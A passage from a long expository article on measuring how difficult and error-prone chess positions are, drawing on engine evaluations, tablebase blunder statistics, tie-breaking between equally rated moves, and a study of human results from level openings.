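Regan (2024), in *Time and Difficulty*, combines the chance of a mistake with its cost by multiplying the probability of each legal move by its cost and adding up the products:

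expected loss = Σ pᵢuᵢ

With only two moves to choose from and Barthelemy's probabilities, this becomes Δ/(1 + e^(Δ/Δ₀)). For a beginner it gives:

| Gap (centipawns) | Chance of missing the best move | Information cost (bits) | Expected loss (centipawns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 50 | 38% | 0.68 | 19 |
| 128 | 22% | 0.35 | 28 |
| 300 | 4.7% | 0.07 | 14 |
| 600 | 0.2% | 0.004 | 1.5 |

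The expected loss is greatest at an intermediate gap, about 1.28 times Δ₀, where mistakes are both fairly common and fairly large. Neither high nor low entropy identifies this region. The peak also changes with skill. For an expert with a Δ₀ of 10 centipawns, it occurs at a gap of 13 centipawns, where the expected loss is only about 3 centipawns.

The model's main weakness, which also affects these figures, is that it assumes a larger gap always makes the best move easier to find. It predicts almost no mistakes at a gap of 600, whether the best move is a recapture or a quiet retreat that works because of something twelve moves later. Centipawns are also an imperfect measure of how much a mistake matters, since one loss of 300 usually decides a level game, while the opponent's own mistakes may make up for several losses of 50.

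### The WDL sharpness score

The chess blogger ChessEngineLab takes a different route, through Leela's probabilities of a win (W), draw (D) and loss (L). A Leela developer supplied the formula, which the engine's developers were using for a setting that adapts its play to weaker opponents:

sharpness = (2 / (ln(1/W − 1) + ln(1/L − 1)))²

If White wins a quarter of the games and loses a quarter, each logarithm is ln 3 ≈ 1.10, and the score is (2/2.20)² ≈ 0.83. If White wins 5 per cent and loses 5 per cent, each logarithm is ln 19 ≈ 2.94, and the score is about 0.12. White's expected result is 0.5 in both cases, so the score can distinguish positions with the same expected result.

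Ajedrecista, in *WDL contempt of Lc0 is inversely proportional to (drawelo)^2*, connects the formula to an older parameter that engine programmers use for how often a pairing ends in a draw. In a reply on the same forum thread, Oliver Roese shows that a much simpler expression, WL/D, ranks positions in the same order. The reason is that

(1/W − 1)(1/L − 1) = 1 + D/(WL),

so the sum of the logarithms depends only on D/(WL). The score rises when both sides have chances and falls when draws are likely.

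ChessEngineLab's tests are informal. Among openings that begin with the king's pawn, the King's Gambit came out sharpest and the Berlin Defence came out calmer than the Marshall Attack, which matches the blogger's judgement. The Grünfeld Defence scored lower than expected. In one level position, the score fell from 0.31 to 0.16 when the blogger removed the queens and rooks. If both sides were equally likely to win, those scores would correspond to a winning chance of about 14 and 8 per cent for each side. The tests are a useful check that the formula gives sensible results, but they don't show that people make more mistakes in positions with high scores.

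The formula also behaves strangely away from equality:

| Win | Draw | Loss | Expected result | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 25% | 50% | 25% | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 40% | 59.9% | 0.1% | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.985 | 8.1 |

A nearly won position leads to so few draws that its score is about ten times that of a level position in which half the games are decisive. Yet a position in which Black loses 40 per cent of the time and White almost never loses gets a lower score than the calmest level position in the table. The score is therefore best used to compare positions with similar expected results and risks on both sides. It doesn't show which side is in danger, because swapping W and L leaves it unchanged.

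Sharpness also depends on the engine. According to Stockfish's *WDL model*, the engine computes win, draw and loss probabilities from the evaluation and the move number, though NextChessMove's record of the September 2026 refit lists the amount of material instead of the move number. Two positions with the same evaluation and material therefore get the same probabilities and the same sharpness. Leela's neural network estimates the probabilities for each position separately, so its sharpness scores for two such positions can differ.

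Sharpness scores from different engines are not comparable either. Lc0 (2023), the Leela project's announcement of version 0.30, gives a draw rate of about 58 per cent from the starting position for strong recent networks, compared with Stockfish's 98.7 per cent for a level position. If wins and losses were evenly split, the sharpness scores would be about 0.57 for Leela and 0.04 for Stockfish.

### A draw that depends on a chain of only moves

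Leela's network learns its probabilities from self-play games. The developers adjust how random the moves in those games are, and they correct the data for blunders that training introduces on purpose. The estimates still reflect Leela's errors rather than a person's.

Suppose Black must find ten moves in a row, each the only one that holds the draw, while White risks nothing. An engine that finds each move 99.9 per cent of the time holds the draw in about 99 per cent of games (0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.99). It would give White a 1 per cent chance of winning and a 99 per cent chance of drawing, for an expected result of 0.505, almost the same as in a dead draw. A person who finds each move 90 per cent of the time holds the draw in only about 35 per cent of games (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), which lowers Black's expected result from 0.5 to about 0.17.

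The sharpness score for this position is zero because the engine gives White no chance of losing. Using the human probabilities instead still gives zero, since White's chance of losing is also zero there. Even if we allow White to lose one game in a thousand, the human figures give a score of only 0.10. The score misses the danger because the engine's probabilities reflect its own accurate play, and because the formula gives a low score when only one side is at risk.

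Leela's estimates show some dangers that Stockfish's 0.0 does not, as in game 53 of the championship final described earlier. A commenter in the Lichess discussion of *Using LC0's WDL to Analyze Games* imagines a position that Stockfish gives a 100 per cent chance of a draw, and suggests that Leela might give it 10–80–10 or 30–60–10, in percentages for a win, draw and loss. Those estimates would have sharpness scores of 0.21 and 0.43. How much of the danger the estimates show depends on how well the engine plays the position, and they do not reflect a chain of only moves that Leela always finds.

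Lc0 lets the user enter the players' ratings and widens or narrows the probabilities to suit their accuracy, which makes the estimates more realistic on average. But according to the announcement, the search keeps its full strength and still finds combinations beyond the stated playing level. And if the engine gives the same probabilities to a dead draw and to a position that can be held only by finding the single drawing move ten times, a general widening can't distinguish them.

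Counting "only moves", where just one move avoids a worse result, would reveal the chain, but it would also flag many quiet positions. Another commenter on Lichess notes that a long series of exchanges may leave each side exactly one drawing move at every turn. The count has to exclude obvious recaptures and replies to check, or assign each only move its own probability of being missed.

### How the analysis changes with depth

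A hidden move often looks poor in a shallow search and good in a deep one. Two groups of researchers have used this difference to measure difficulty without assuming that a large gap makes a move easy to find.

Guid and Bratko analysed games from world championship matches with the program Crafty, which searched each position to depths from 2 to 12 half-moves. Their complexity measure starts at zero. Whenever a deeper search produces a different best move, the program adds the gap between the best and second-best moves at that depth:

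complexity = Σ |E₁ − E₂|, over the depths at which the best move changes

If the best move changes at depth 4, where the gap is 0.20 pawns, and again at depth 8, where it is 0.50, the complexity is 0.70. If the engine alternates between two exactly equal moves at every depth, the complexity is zero, whereas a plain count of the changes would give ten. Unlike Barthelemy's entropy, this measure therefore doesn't count harmless choices as difficult.

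The results look plausible to chess players. Positions from the games of José Raúl Capablanca, known for his simple style, had an average complexity of 0.275, while those of the attacking player Mikhail Tal averaged 0.403. The champions' average error rose with complexity across more than 37,000 positions. However, the complexity scores and the error measurements both came from Crafty. When its best move keeps changing, its final choice is also less reliable, so some of the apparent human errors may be Crafty's own.

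An engine's evaluation can be uncertain even when its best move stays the same. In *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, Guid and Bratko had ten programs evaluate a position from a 1914 game between Emanuel Lasker and Capablanca, each searching 12 half-moves deep. The evaluations ranged from −0.35 to +0.20 pawns, and two successive versions of Deep Shredder differed by 0.35 pawns. A difference of 0.20 pawns between two moves therefore means little in such a position.

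Biswas and Regan analysed each move with Stockfish at every depth from 1 to 19. For move i at depth d, they calculate its shortfall δ(i,d) from the best move at that depth, using the scaled differences described above. The move's swing is

swing(i) = Σ (δ(i,d) − δ(i,D)), summed over all depths up to the greatest depth D

A positive swing means the move looks worse in shallow searches than it turns out to be. For example, a move with shortfalls of 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0 at four increasing depths has a swing of +1.6. A move with shortfalls of 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.9 has a swing of −2.2, and Biswas and Regan call such a move a trap because it looks good until the search goes deep enough. A move with no shortfall at any depth has a swing of zero. It ties with the first move at the final depth but should be much easier to find.

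They also define two measures for the whole position. Complexity compares the engine's list of moves and values at each depth with the list at the next depth. An agreement coefficient τ is 1 if the two lists match and −1 if they are reversed, and poor moves have little effect on it:

complexity κ = 1 − average τ

If three successive comparisons give 1, 0.5 and 0.9, the average is 0.8 and the complexity, κ, is 0.2. Difficulty is κ times ρ, the depth by which half of the position's total swing has occurred, with later depths weighted more heavily. With κ at 0.2, the difficulty is 0.8 if the swing comes early, at ρ = 4, and 2.4 if it comes late, at ρ = 12.

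Biswas and Regan tested the measures on tournament games by players rated near fixed Elo levels. Elo is the standard scale of playing strength, on which 2200 is a master and only the very best exceed 2800. Players near 2700 chose the engine's best move 91 per cent of the time in the easiest positions and 40 per cent in the hardest, while players near 2200 went from 85 to 32 per cent. The players near 2700 found the best move 72 per cent of the time when its swing was below 1 and 29 per cent of the time when its swing was in the highest band.

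These effects are large and appear at every skill level. But they don't show how much each mistake worsened the player's position, because a player who chooses a nearly equal move counts as having missed the best one, just as a player who loses a piece does. Biswas and Regan also acknowledge that they haven't separated the effects of swing, complexity and difficulty.

Swing and the gap are most useful together. A recapture has a large gap at every depth, so missing it is a serious mistake but an unlikely one. If a move becomes the engine's top choice only at depth 15 and then leads by 300 centipawns, missing it is a serious mistake and an easy one to make. Barthelemy's formula uses only the final gap, so it gives the two moves the same slip rate if their final gaps are equal.

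### Attacked pieces and tension on the board

Barthelemy's fragility score needs no engine at all. In his network of pieces, an arrow runs from each piece to every piece that it attacks or defends, and the score is

F = Σ g(p) × a(p)

where a(p) is 1 if piece p is under attack and 0 otherwise. The centrality g(p) is the share of ordered pairs of other pieces whose shortest connection runs through p. If a pair has several equally short connections, each counts as a fraction.

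Suppose the board has six pieces: a white rook, a white pawn, a black knight, a black bishop and the two kings. The rook attacks the knight, which defends the bishop and attacks the pawn. No other pair is connected. The knight lies on the routes from rook to bishop and from rook to pawn. Those are 2 of the 5 × 4 = 20 ordered pairs of other pieces, so the knight's g is 0.1. The pawn is also under attack, but no route runs through it, so it adds nothing to F, which is 0.1. If the rook moves away and attacks nothing, F falls to zero.

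Barthelemy calculated F throughout 20,685 games, nearly all of them by famous players. It typically peaked around move 16, and in about 60 per cent of games the most central attacked piece at the peak was a pawn. On average, F rose over about eight moves and took about fifteen to fall. The curve was nearly the same for every human player, but F fell more slowly in Stockfish's games against other engines.

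Barthelemy regards the peak as a turning point, partly because the evaluation was usually small before it and often large afterwards. But evaluations tend to grow as a game goes on. *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (2025) reports a steady rise with each half-move in games that end in a win or loss. Splitting decisive games at any point around move 16 would probably show something similar, so the comparison needs a control. He also checked the peak against the most admired moves in famous games. In Karpov against Kasparov in 1985, the peak fell on such a move, but in Nigel Short's 1991 win over Jan Timman, it came about fourteen moves before one.

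F doesn't use evaluations or piece values, so it can't measure how much a mistake would worsen a player's position. A crowded position may have many attacked pieces and still offer several safe moves. A pawn ending that depends on one exact king move may have no attacked pieces and an F of zero.

### Using the measures to compare two moves

Only swing scores an individual move. The other measures score a position, or a line of play that starts from one:

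| Measure | What it scores | What it mainly captures |
|---|---|---|
| Gap, spread | Position | Cost of missing the best move |
| Low entropy over the candidates, read as sharp | Position | How far the value depends on one move, and so the cost of missing it |
| Barthelemy's S | Line of play | Difficulty of matching the engine's moves, inferred from the gaps |
| Expected loss | Position | Difficulty and cost together |
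| WDL sharpness | Position | Uncertainty of the result, between players like the engine |
| Guid and Bratko's complexity | Position | Uncertainty of the engine's choice, weighted by the gap |
| Swing | Move | Difficulty of seeing what the move is worth |
| Biswas and Regan's complexity and difficulty | Position | Uncertainty of the engine's ranking and the depth at which it settles |
| Barthelemy's F | Position | Tension between the pieces |

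A player has to measure the position after each move to tell two tied moves apart. A measure taken before the move is the same for both, because both start from the same position. The gap between the scores of the best and second-best moves, for example, is zero if the tied moves are the top two.

A gap measured right after a move describes the opponent's next decision, which is easy to overlook. Suppose White has two moves, both evaluated at 0.00. After move A, Black has to find an only move with a gap of 300 centipawns, and White's next decision is harmless. After move B, Black's decision is harmless, but White then has to find the only move. A player who measures the gap directly after each move gets 300 for A and 0 for B, and may conclude that B is safer, even though B is the move that puts White at risk.

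Barthelemy's S, summed over both players' decisions, is about 1.07 bits for both A and B at the beginner setting. White's share is 1 bit after A, where White chooses between equally good moves, and 0.07 bits after B, where White must find the only move. Splitting S by colour therefore favours B, which is the wrong choice. Expected loss correctly favours A if Black's losses are counted as White's gains. With both players at the beginner setting, White gains an average of 14 centipawns from Black's possible mistake after A and loses an average of 14 from White's own after B.

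This calculation follows only the engine's main line. Human opponents often play something else, and the difficult decision may come up only after their second- or third-best reply. A fuller calculation would include every plausible reply and weight each one by how often players of the opponent's strength choose it, which requires records of human games.

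## Human errors where the truth is known or the moves are tied

Records of human games can supply the error rates that engine analysis lacks, if we can reliably tell which moves were errors. Tablebases make this possible for positions with few pieces, and Anderson and colleagues used them to count how often people spoil won and drawn endings. Nobody can label errors exactly in positions with more pieces, but researchers have looked at which move people choose when an engine gives two moves the same score.

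### Counting the possible mistakes

Anderson and colleagues started with about 200 million games played by amateurs on the Free Internet Chess Server and about a million games from top international tournaments. They kept every position with six or fewer pieces and looked up every legal move in a tablebase. They dropped positions that were already lost for the player to move, because no move can make those worse. That left 24.6 million decisions by online players and 880,000 by top-level players.

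If a position has n legal moves and b of them are blunders, its blunder potential is

β = b / n

β is the chance that a player who picks a legal move at random will blunder. If 15 of 20 legal moves turn a draw into a loss, β is 0.75. It never reaches 1, because at least one move always keeps the minimax value.

For a given number of legal moves, people generally blundered more often as the number of possible blunders rose. The trend continued up to positions with only one correct move, even though many of those moves are obvious recaptures. People also missed the only correct move more often when there were more legal moves.

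A simple model fits the overall pattern well. It assumes that a player is c times as likely to choose any particular non-blunder as any particular blunder, which gives

blunder rate = b / (c(n − b) + b) = β / (c − (c − 1)β)

A player with c = 1 moves at random. The best fit was a c of about 15 for the online players and about 100 for the top-level players. Those values imply the following blunder rates:

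| Legal moves | Blunders among them | β | Online players | Top-level players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9 | 0.90 | 37.5% | 8.3% |
| 30 | 29 | 0.97 | 66% | 22% |

The earlier example of two drawing defences used a 5 per cent chance that White misses each only move. In this model, the error rate of top-level players reaches 5 per cent at about six legal moves, while that of online players is above 5 per cent even with two.

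Anderson and colleagues attribute the difference between 15 and 100 to skill. Time probably contributes too, since many of the online games gave each player three minutes in total, and tournament players normally get far longer. The model also treats all blunders alike, whether they turn a win into a draw or into a loss, and whether they are obvious or well hidden. Its rates are averages over many positions and can be far off for a single position.

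### The position against the player

Among online players rated between 1200 and 1800, raising a position's blunder potential (β) by 0.2 increased the error rate more than an extra 600 rating points reduced it. Every rating group in that range blundered less often at a given β than the best group did at β + 0.2. A 600-point gap is large enough that the stronger player can expect to score about 97 per cent against the weaker one. Players rated 2700 blundered more often at a β of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3.

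These findings are compatible because a small difference per move adds up over a game. Suppose one player errs on 2 per cent of moves and another on 4 per cent. They would be hard to tell apart from any single move, but over 40 moves the first has a 45 per cent chance of making no error and the second only 20 per cent.

Time pressure also mattered less than the position. Players rated in the 1500s blundered less often with 8 to 12 seconds left than with over a minute left in positions whose blunder potential was 0.2 higher. Blunders became much more common only in the last ten seconds or so. Players were more likely to get a move wrong when they spent longer on it, presumably because they took more time when they didn't know what to do.

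At each level of blunder potential, a higher rating reduced the error rate by about the same proportion. This pattern did not hold in some individual positions. The most common endgame positions came up thousands of times online, often enough to compare players of different ratings in exactly the same position. In most of the examples Anderson and colleagues show, stronger players blundered less, but in some ("skill-neutral") rating made almost no difference, and in others ("skill-anomalous") stronger players blundered *more*.

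In the anomalous examples, the player to move had a forced win and could not do worse than draw, so the stronger players had nothing to gain by giving up the win to set a trap. The paper doesn't explain these positions, but they show that a player's rating alone isn't enough to predict how often they will slip in a particular position, even though ratings work well on average.

### Predicting blunders

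Anderson and colleagues then tried to predict individual blunders. They took decisions from the 320,000 positions that came up most often online and built a sample of 600,000, half of them blunders, so that guessing would be right half the time. They trained decision trees, which sort cases by a series of simple tests, on different kinds of information:

| Information used | Correct predictions |
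|---|---|
| Blunder potential alone | 73% |
| Blunder potential and the numbers of blunders and non-blunders | 73% |
| The opponent's options one move later | 72% |
| All of the position features above | 75% |
| Both players' ratings | 55% |
| Time left | 53% |
| Everything | 75% |

Adding ratings and time did not improve the trees' accuracy once they had the position features. For top-level players, the position features alone again gave the full accuracy of 77 per cent.

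The researchers also gave chess players a quiz that showed them two positions and asked in which one White had blundered. About 720 people gave roughly 6,000 answers and got 69 per cent right, while the algorithm got 79 per cent right on the same kind of question. The people could see the whole board, whereas the algorithm got most of its accuracy from one number. But that number comes from a tablebase, so a player could not calculate it during a game.

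The features two moves deep come from looking at each position the player could move to, and counting the opponent's legal replies and how many of those would be blunders. The researchers pooled the counts over all the moves that were blunders, and separately over all those that weren't:

β₁ = opponent's possible blunders after a blunder / opponent's legal moves after a blunder

β₀ = the same ratio after a non-blunder

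If β₁ is high, the opponent will find it hard to punish a blunder, so the player may also find it hard to recognise one. To test whether this matters, the researchers compared positions with the same n and b. The two-move features alone then predicted 70 per cent of cases correctly, and adding ratings and time raised this only to 71 per cent. A high β₁ did go with more blunders in positions with an only move, but it went with fewer in positions with just one possible blunder. The researchers could not explain the second result.

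Skill was more useful for predicting blunders when the exact position was held fixed. In the 25 positions with more than 500 recorded blunders each, predictions from the player's rating alone were correct in 62 per cent of cases, and predictions from rating and time together in 63 per cent. Ratings therefore predicted poorly in the full sample because the positions varied so much, not because skill is unimportant within a position.

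### Blunder potential and the choice between tied moves

Blunder potential describes the decision a player faces now. To rank two drawing moves, a player has to calculate it after each one, as with the engine measures of a position.

Suppose the opponent has ten legal replies to move A, one of which loses, and ten to move B, nine of which lose. The fitted curve for online players gives the opponent a 0.7 per cent chance of choosing a losing reply after A and a 37.5 per cent chance after B. The data support this use of the curve, at least on average, because the study measured decisions like the opponent's reply. But the curve does not account for how obvious the one safe reply to B is, or for the decisions the first player will face later.

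β₀ comes close to the quantity needed but pools the opponent's replies after *all* the non-blunders, so it can't separate A from B either. The researchers also used it to predict the first player's mistake. They didn't test whether the opponent's blunder potential after each of two tied moves predicts who goes on to win.

### Moves that an engine rates as equal

Regan (2018) reports in *London Calling* that engine evaluations give a single best move in just over 90 per cent of ordinary positions, which leaves nearly one in ten with a tie for first place.

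*Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) found that when moves tied for best, players chose the one the engine happened to list first significantly more often, and to a similar degree at all the rating levels studied. Regan, a computer scientist and International Master, models the chance that a player will choose each move from the engine's values alone, which would make tied moves equally popular. To make the model fit, Regan and Haworth had to treat the later-listed moves as 0.03 pawns worse.

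Regan (2012) gives the fullest account in *When is a Law “Natural”?*. He used the engine Rybka 3 at depth 13 and counted cases in which two moves tied and the player chose one of them. Players chose the first-listed move 38,048 times, or 58.26 per cent. The post prints the total as 55,306, but the percentage fits 65,306. With three tied moves, the shares were 44, 32 and 24 per cent, so players again preferred each move to the next by roughly 58 to 42.

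The preference persisted even for bad moves, where Regan had expected it to disappear. When two tied moves were both at least a full pawn worse than the best move, players who chose one of them chose the first-listed in 827 of 1,392 cases, or 59 per cent (totals summed from the counts in his post). The preference also didn't seem to depend on the player's rating or the stage of the game.

Biswas and Regan later found that tied moves differ in swing, which is higher when a move looks worse in shallow searches than in the deepest one. Using Stockfish at depth 19, they found a mean swing of 1.27 for the first-listed move and 1.99 for the second over 28,782 cases. In three-way ties, the means were 1.26, 2.04 and 2.65. The first-listed move had the lower mean swing at every rating level.

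### Why the listing order carries information

An engine searches to depth 1, then 2, then 3, and re-sorts its list of moves after each round. Programmers usually use a stable sort, which leaves tied moves in their existing order, so a move can overtake another only by getting a higher value.

Suppose move A is worth 0.30 at depth 11 and 0.25 at depth 12, while move B is worth 0.10 and then 0.15. At depth 13 both reach 0.20. A stays first because B has caught up but not overtaken it. If B had gone ahead at depth 12, B would be first instead. The final order therefore shows which move was ahead when their values last differed. If the values never differed, it shows only the order in which the engine first considered the moves, as a commenter on Regan's post pointed out.

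People search less deeply than engines, so they may be reacting to the same early advantage. Regan and Haworth suspected this in the slides for their 2011 paper, but they couldn't check because Rybka hid the results of its shallowest searches. The swing figures support the idea, though the evidence is weaker because they come from Stockfish and the 58 per cent comes from Rybka. Biswas and Regan took the 58 per cent from earlier studies and didn't report how often players chose each move in their own set of ties. In a comment on the 2012 post, Regan said Stockfish was showing similar behaviour so far. A more direct test would be to find ties in which the first-listed move has the *higher* swing and see whether players still prefer it.

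Regan's later *Depth of Satisficing* (2015) gives indirect support. It describes his analysis, with Biswas, of 1.08 million moves from more than 17,500 games. For the moves that players had chosen wrongly, they found the search depth at which the engine, on average, began to prefer the correct move. This depth was close to zero for novices and rose steadily with rating, but barely passed 10 for the best players. It fell between moves 26 and 40, when players are often short of time. People seem to stop thinking while a move still looks good, which would also favour the tied move that looks good sooner. However, the analysis doesn't test ties, because these moves were unequal.

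The pattern in ties may not hold for every engine. *Four Data Science Curveballs*, a set of slides on the same research, warns that minor features of the standard routines that engines call can disturb such data. For example, if an engine's sorting routine shuffled tied moves, their order would no longer reflect anything about earlier depths.

### How close this comes to a natural experiment

Tied moves offer something close to a natural experiment, in which circumstances outside the researcher's control divide otherwise similar cases into groups. The same player can choose either move in the same position, with the same time on the clock, and the engine gives both moves the same final value. The player never sees the engine's list. A difference in how often people choose the two moves therefore can't come from differences in skill, time or the difficulty of the position.

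But nobody assigned the order at random. A move that looks good early may also be a capture or a check, or may look more natural. Regan suspected that many ties are between two moves that do the same job, one of which appeals more to people and rates higher in the engine's basic scoring. If so, we would learn little about fragility from the preference, because both moves would lead to much the same game.

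The tied moves may also not be truly equal. Regan and Haworth rate Rybka at this depth at about 2650 to 2700, below the best human players, and a deeper search might separate the moves. Rounding contributes a little, since engines can store values more precisely than they display them. Regan estimates that rounding would make the first-listed move better by a third of a centipawn on average. In his model, the 58–42 split corresponds to a difference of about 1.5 centipawns, so rounding alone doesn't explain it.

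Another result is harder to explain in any of these ways. When two moves differed in value by 1 to 5 centipawns, the preference for the better one faded towards 50–50 as both moves got worse. When the moves were exactly tied, the preference for the earlier-listed one persisted even among blunders. In 2018 Regan was still adjusting for ties. When he fitted a revised model to 168 games from an 1883 London tournament, it predicted that players would choose a tied but later-listed move about 381 times, and they did so 330 times. That difference is within the range of chance for one tournament, but he reports that the model tends to overpredict these choices.

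Even if the moves are truly equal, people's preference for one doesn't show that they lose more often after choosing the other. A commenter on the 2012 post suggested that when a line's value becomes clear only after a long search, both players have more chances to go wrong. If so, the late-emerging move would suit a player with plenty of time facing an opponent with little. One could test this by comparing the results of equally rated players after the first-listed and second-listed moves, but neither the 2012 post nor the 2015 paper on swing does so.

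In a reply to a comment on *Depth of Satisficing*, Regan does report one difference in results between positions with the same evaluation from a player's point of view. A person's expected score is 2 to 3 per cent lower when it is their turn to move than when it is the opponent's. The effect is absent from games between computers. He thinks this is simply because the player to move has the first chance to blunder.

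### Choosing the hardest problem for a fallible opponent

The studies so far looked at what people did in positions that came up in their games. In solved endings, a computer can deliberately choose among equally good moves and see whether the opponent makes more mistakes. Jansen (1992), in *Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search*, tried this with king and queen against king and rook. With perfect play, the side with the queen wins nearly all such positions, but it may need 31 moves, and the defender can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture.

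In Jansen's experiments, a program with a tablebase defended with the rook against seven people and one chess computer, over 43 games. He measured each mistake by how many moves it added to the win. An average of one added move per turn meant that the attacker made no progress.

Two of his programs always chose a move that delayed defeat as long as possible. When several moves delayed it equally long, program R picked one at random, while program B picked the one after which the smallest share of the opponent's replies were best. Program B in effect used blunder potential one move ahead, counting any opponent's move that delays the win as a blunder.

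The computer opponent gives the cleanest comparison of R and B because it played the same two starting positions against both. Its average mistake was 0.58 moves against R and 0.67 against B from one position, and 0.73 and 0.84 from the other. By the counts in Jansen's table, one human master lost about 0.7 moves per turn against R and 1.2 against B, but an International Master lost about 1.2 against R and 0.7 against B. After studying the ending, the International Master did about equally well against both. The human games were few and began from different positions, so they don't show whether B's way of breaking ties helped.

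Jansen's other programs gave up a few moves of resistance to reach positions that looked harder for a person. This stronger form of speculative play produced more mistakes. Against the first such program, the average mistake rose from 0.99 to 1.36 moves per turn, but the program's own concessions offset the gain, leaving the attacker a net loss of 0.94. A second version raised the average from 0.95 to 1.28, with a net loss of 0.99. A third, which could give up only one move at a time, did better overall than R against two of its three opponents. In these experiments, programs could induce human mistakes on purpose, but the benefit was small or absent after subtracting the moves the programs gave up, a loss that choosing among tied moves avoids.

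### Haworth's fallible player

Program B in effect assumes an opponent who moves at random. Haworth, in *Reference Fallible Endgame Play*, replaces this opponent with a range of imaginary players of different competence. If a winning player can move to a position that is a moves from victory, the chance of choosing it is proportional to

a⁻ᶜ

where c is the player's competence. At c = 0 every move is equally likely, and as c grows the player approaches perfection. In the published version, Haworth (2003) extends the range to players who prefer the worst moves.

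The best way to break a tie can depend on c. In an invented example, Black is losing and has two moves, after either of which White's best reply leaves ten moves to the win. White also has two worse replies in each case:

| Black's move | Moves to the win after each of White's replies | Average, c = 0 | Average, c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10, 11, 12 | 11.0 | 10.17 |
| Second | 10, 14, 20 | 14.7 | 10.00 |

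Against a random player, Black should choose the second move, which lets the opponent make large mistakes. A player with c = 20 almost never makes large mistakes but sometimes chooses a reply that is only slightly worse than the best one, so the first move is better against that player.

Haworth found both patterns in positions from two games in which the grandmaster Walter Browne had the queen against Belle, a program with a perfect table for this ending. In one position, one of Belle's two tied moves was better against an opponent of any competence. In another, the better move changed when c passed 6.3. A third position had four tied moves. Three were each best over some range of c, and the fourth was never best.

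Since the choice depends on c, Haworth suggests estimating c during the game. The program starts with several possible values, treats them as equally likely, and after each move raises the probability of the values under which that move was more likely. Browne's play in the two games suggested a c of about 20.

Belle apparently chose at random between tied moves. It drew the first game under the 50-move rule, but Browne won the second exactly on move 50, so even a small delay could have changed the result. Belle faced four ties in that game and picked the best option in only one. Haworth calculated afterwards from his model that the best choices had an advantage of about 0.3 moves, and he thinks they might have earned a second draw. The game was not replayed with those choices.

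All these ties are between moves that lose equally slowly. Haworth thinks the most significant use of his players may be in drawn positions, where one mistake can change the result. But his formula requires the number of moves to the win, which a draw doesn't have. He assigns every draw a number just above that of the longest win, and admits that this is arbitrary. He also notes that draws differ, since players are less likely to allow a draw by losing a piece at once than to let a drawn position continue.

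Blunder potential can be calculated without such a number, so an attacker could use it to choose between drawing moves. Anderson and colleagues ask whether strong players already steer opponents towards positions with higher blunder potential, but don't answer the question.

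## Human results from positions that engines call equal

Researchers need many human games to test whether positions with the same evaluation also give people the same results. In July 2026, Park published such a comparison for opening positions on Lichess that Stockfish scores as level. If a position is a draw with perfect play, a lasting advantage for one side in human games must come from the players' mistakes. The results therefore come close to directly measuring how fragile these positions are under the mistakes people actually make.

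### The positions and the expected results

Park selected positions that are common in human play and that Stockfish 18 scores within 10 centipawns of zero. The scores also had to stay stable as the search deepened to 28 half-moves. This left 1,661 positions, all from roughly the first ten moves. They occurred 16.1 million times across about 9 million games played in October 2025, and three quarters of these occurrences were in blitz games.

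Ten centipawns is very little by human standards. Players rated near 2200 lose almost exactly that much per move on average in completely even positions, according to *Daniel Kahneman, 1934–2024* (2024), a blog post that looks for the psychologist's findings in chess data.

The stronger player usually wins, so Park first fitted a curve that predicts White's score from the two ratings and the time control. For equally rated blitz players it predicts about 51.5 per cent. A position's skew is the difference between the actual and predicted scores:

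δ = White's average score − White's average predicted score

If the curve predicts 0.52 and White scores 0.57, the skew is +0.05, or five percentage points in White's favour. A negative skew favours Black. The curve already includes White's usual edge in these positions, so a skew of zero means that White scored as usual, not necessarily 50 per cent.

### Two groups with no accounts in common

Some of the 1,661 positions will look skewed by chance. To see which skews were real, Park randomly assigned every account to group A or group B and kept only the games in which both players belonged to the same group. About half the occurrences remained, about 4 million in each group. This gave each position two skews, measured on separate sets of accounts.

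Whole openings can also favour one side, so Park grouped positions into opening families by their standard ECO codes and subtracted each family's average skew. Park then fitted a line that predicts a position's skew in group B from its skew in group A. The slope of this line, the replication slope, would be 1 if skews carried over in full and 0 if they did not carry over at all. It was 0.69 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 0.74), so a position that leaned four points further towards White than its family in group A leaned about 2.8 points further in group B. Park also shuffled group B's skews within each family 1,000 times, and no shuffle produced a slope that high.

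Even perfectly stable skews would give a slope below 1, because the luck in group A's results doesn't recur in group B's. Park estimates that about 66 per cent of the variation in group A's skews within families is real and the rest is noise. Dividing the uncorrected slope of 0.69 by 0.66 gives about 1.05, close to the 1 expected if skews carried over fully. The uncorrected slope also rises to 0.94 for the 150 most common positions, which have less noise.

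Park then repeated the measurement on games from June 2026, eight months later, with the positions and method fixed in advance. The slope from October to June was 0.90, up from 0.69 mainly because each skew now came from a full month of games instead of half of one. When Park counted only June games between accounts absent from the October data, the slope was 1.01. Players of different strengths also ranked the positions somewhat similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.40 between those rated below 1500 and those rated above 1800.

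All this makes it very unlikely that the skews are noise or the work of a few unusual accounts.

### Most skews are small

The median skew is about 1.8 percentage points in either direction. Near equality, a 100-point rating advantage shifts results by about ten percentage points in these games, so a typical skew has about the same effect as an 18-point rating advantage. Both groups' results leaned towards White in 566 positions and towards Black in 671. In the other 424, the two groups' results did not lean the same way.

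In 71 positions, the skew was at least five points in the same direction in both groups, which is like giving one player 50 extra rating points. Shuffling within families still produced about 24 such positions on average, because it doesn't remove a skew shared by a whole family. The 71 positions also come from only 46 distinct lines of play, so they aren't all independent evidence. The skew reached ten points in four positions, but two of those are consecutive in one forced line, the Traxler Counterattack.

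### Looking for a simpler explanation

Engine scores within the 10-centipawn band can still slightly favour one side, but this explains only about 2 per cent of the variation in the skews within families. A difference of 8 centipawns corresponds to 0.4 points of White's score. Leela also scored all but one of the positions as roughly level.

Whose turn it is looks like a better explanation. *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, by Regan, Biswas and Zhou, reports that people score 2 to 3 per cent lower when they are the ones to move, which is about the size of a typical skew. But when Park included the side to move in the prediction curve, the replication slope hardly changed, at 0.68.

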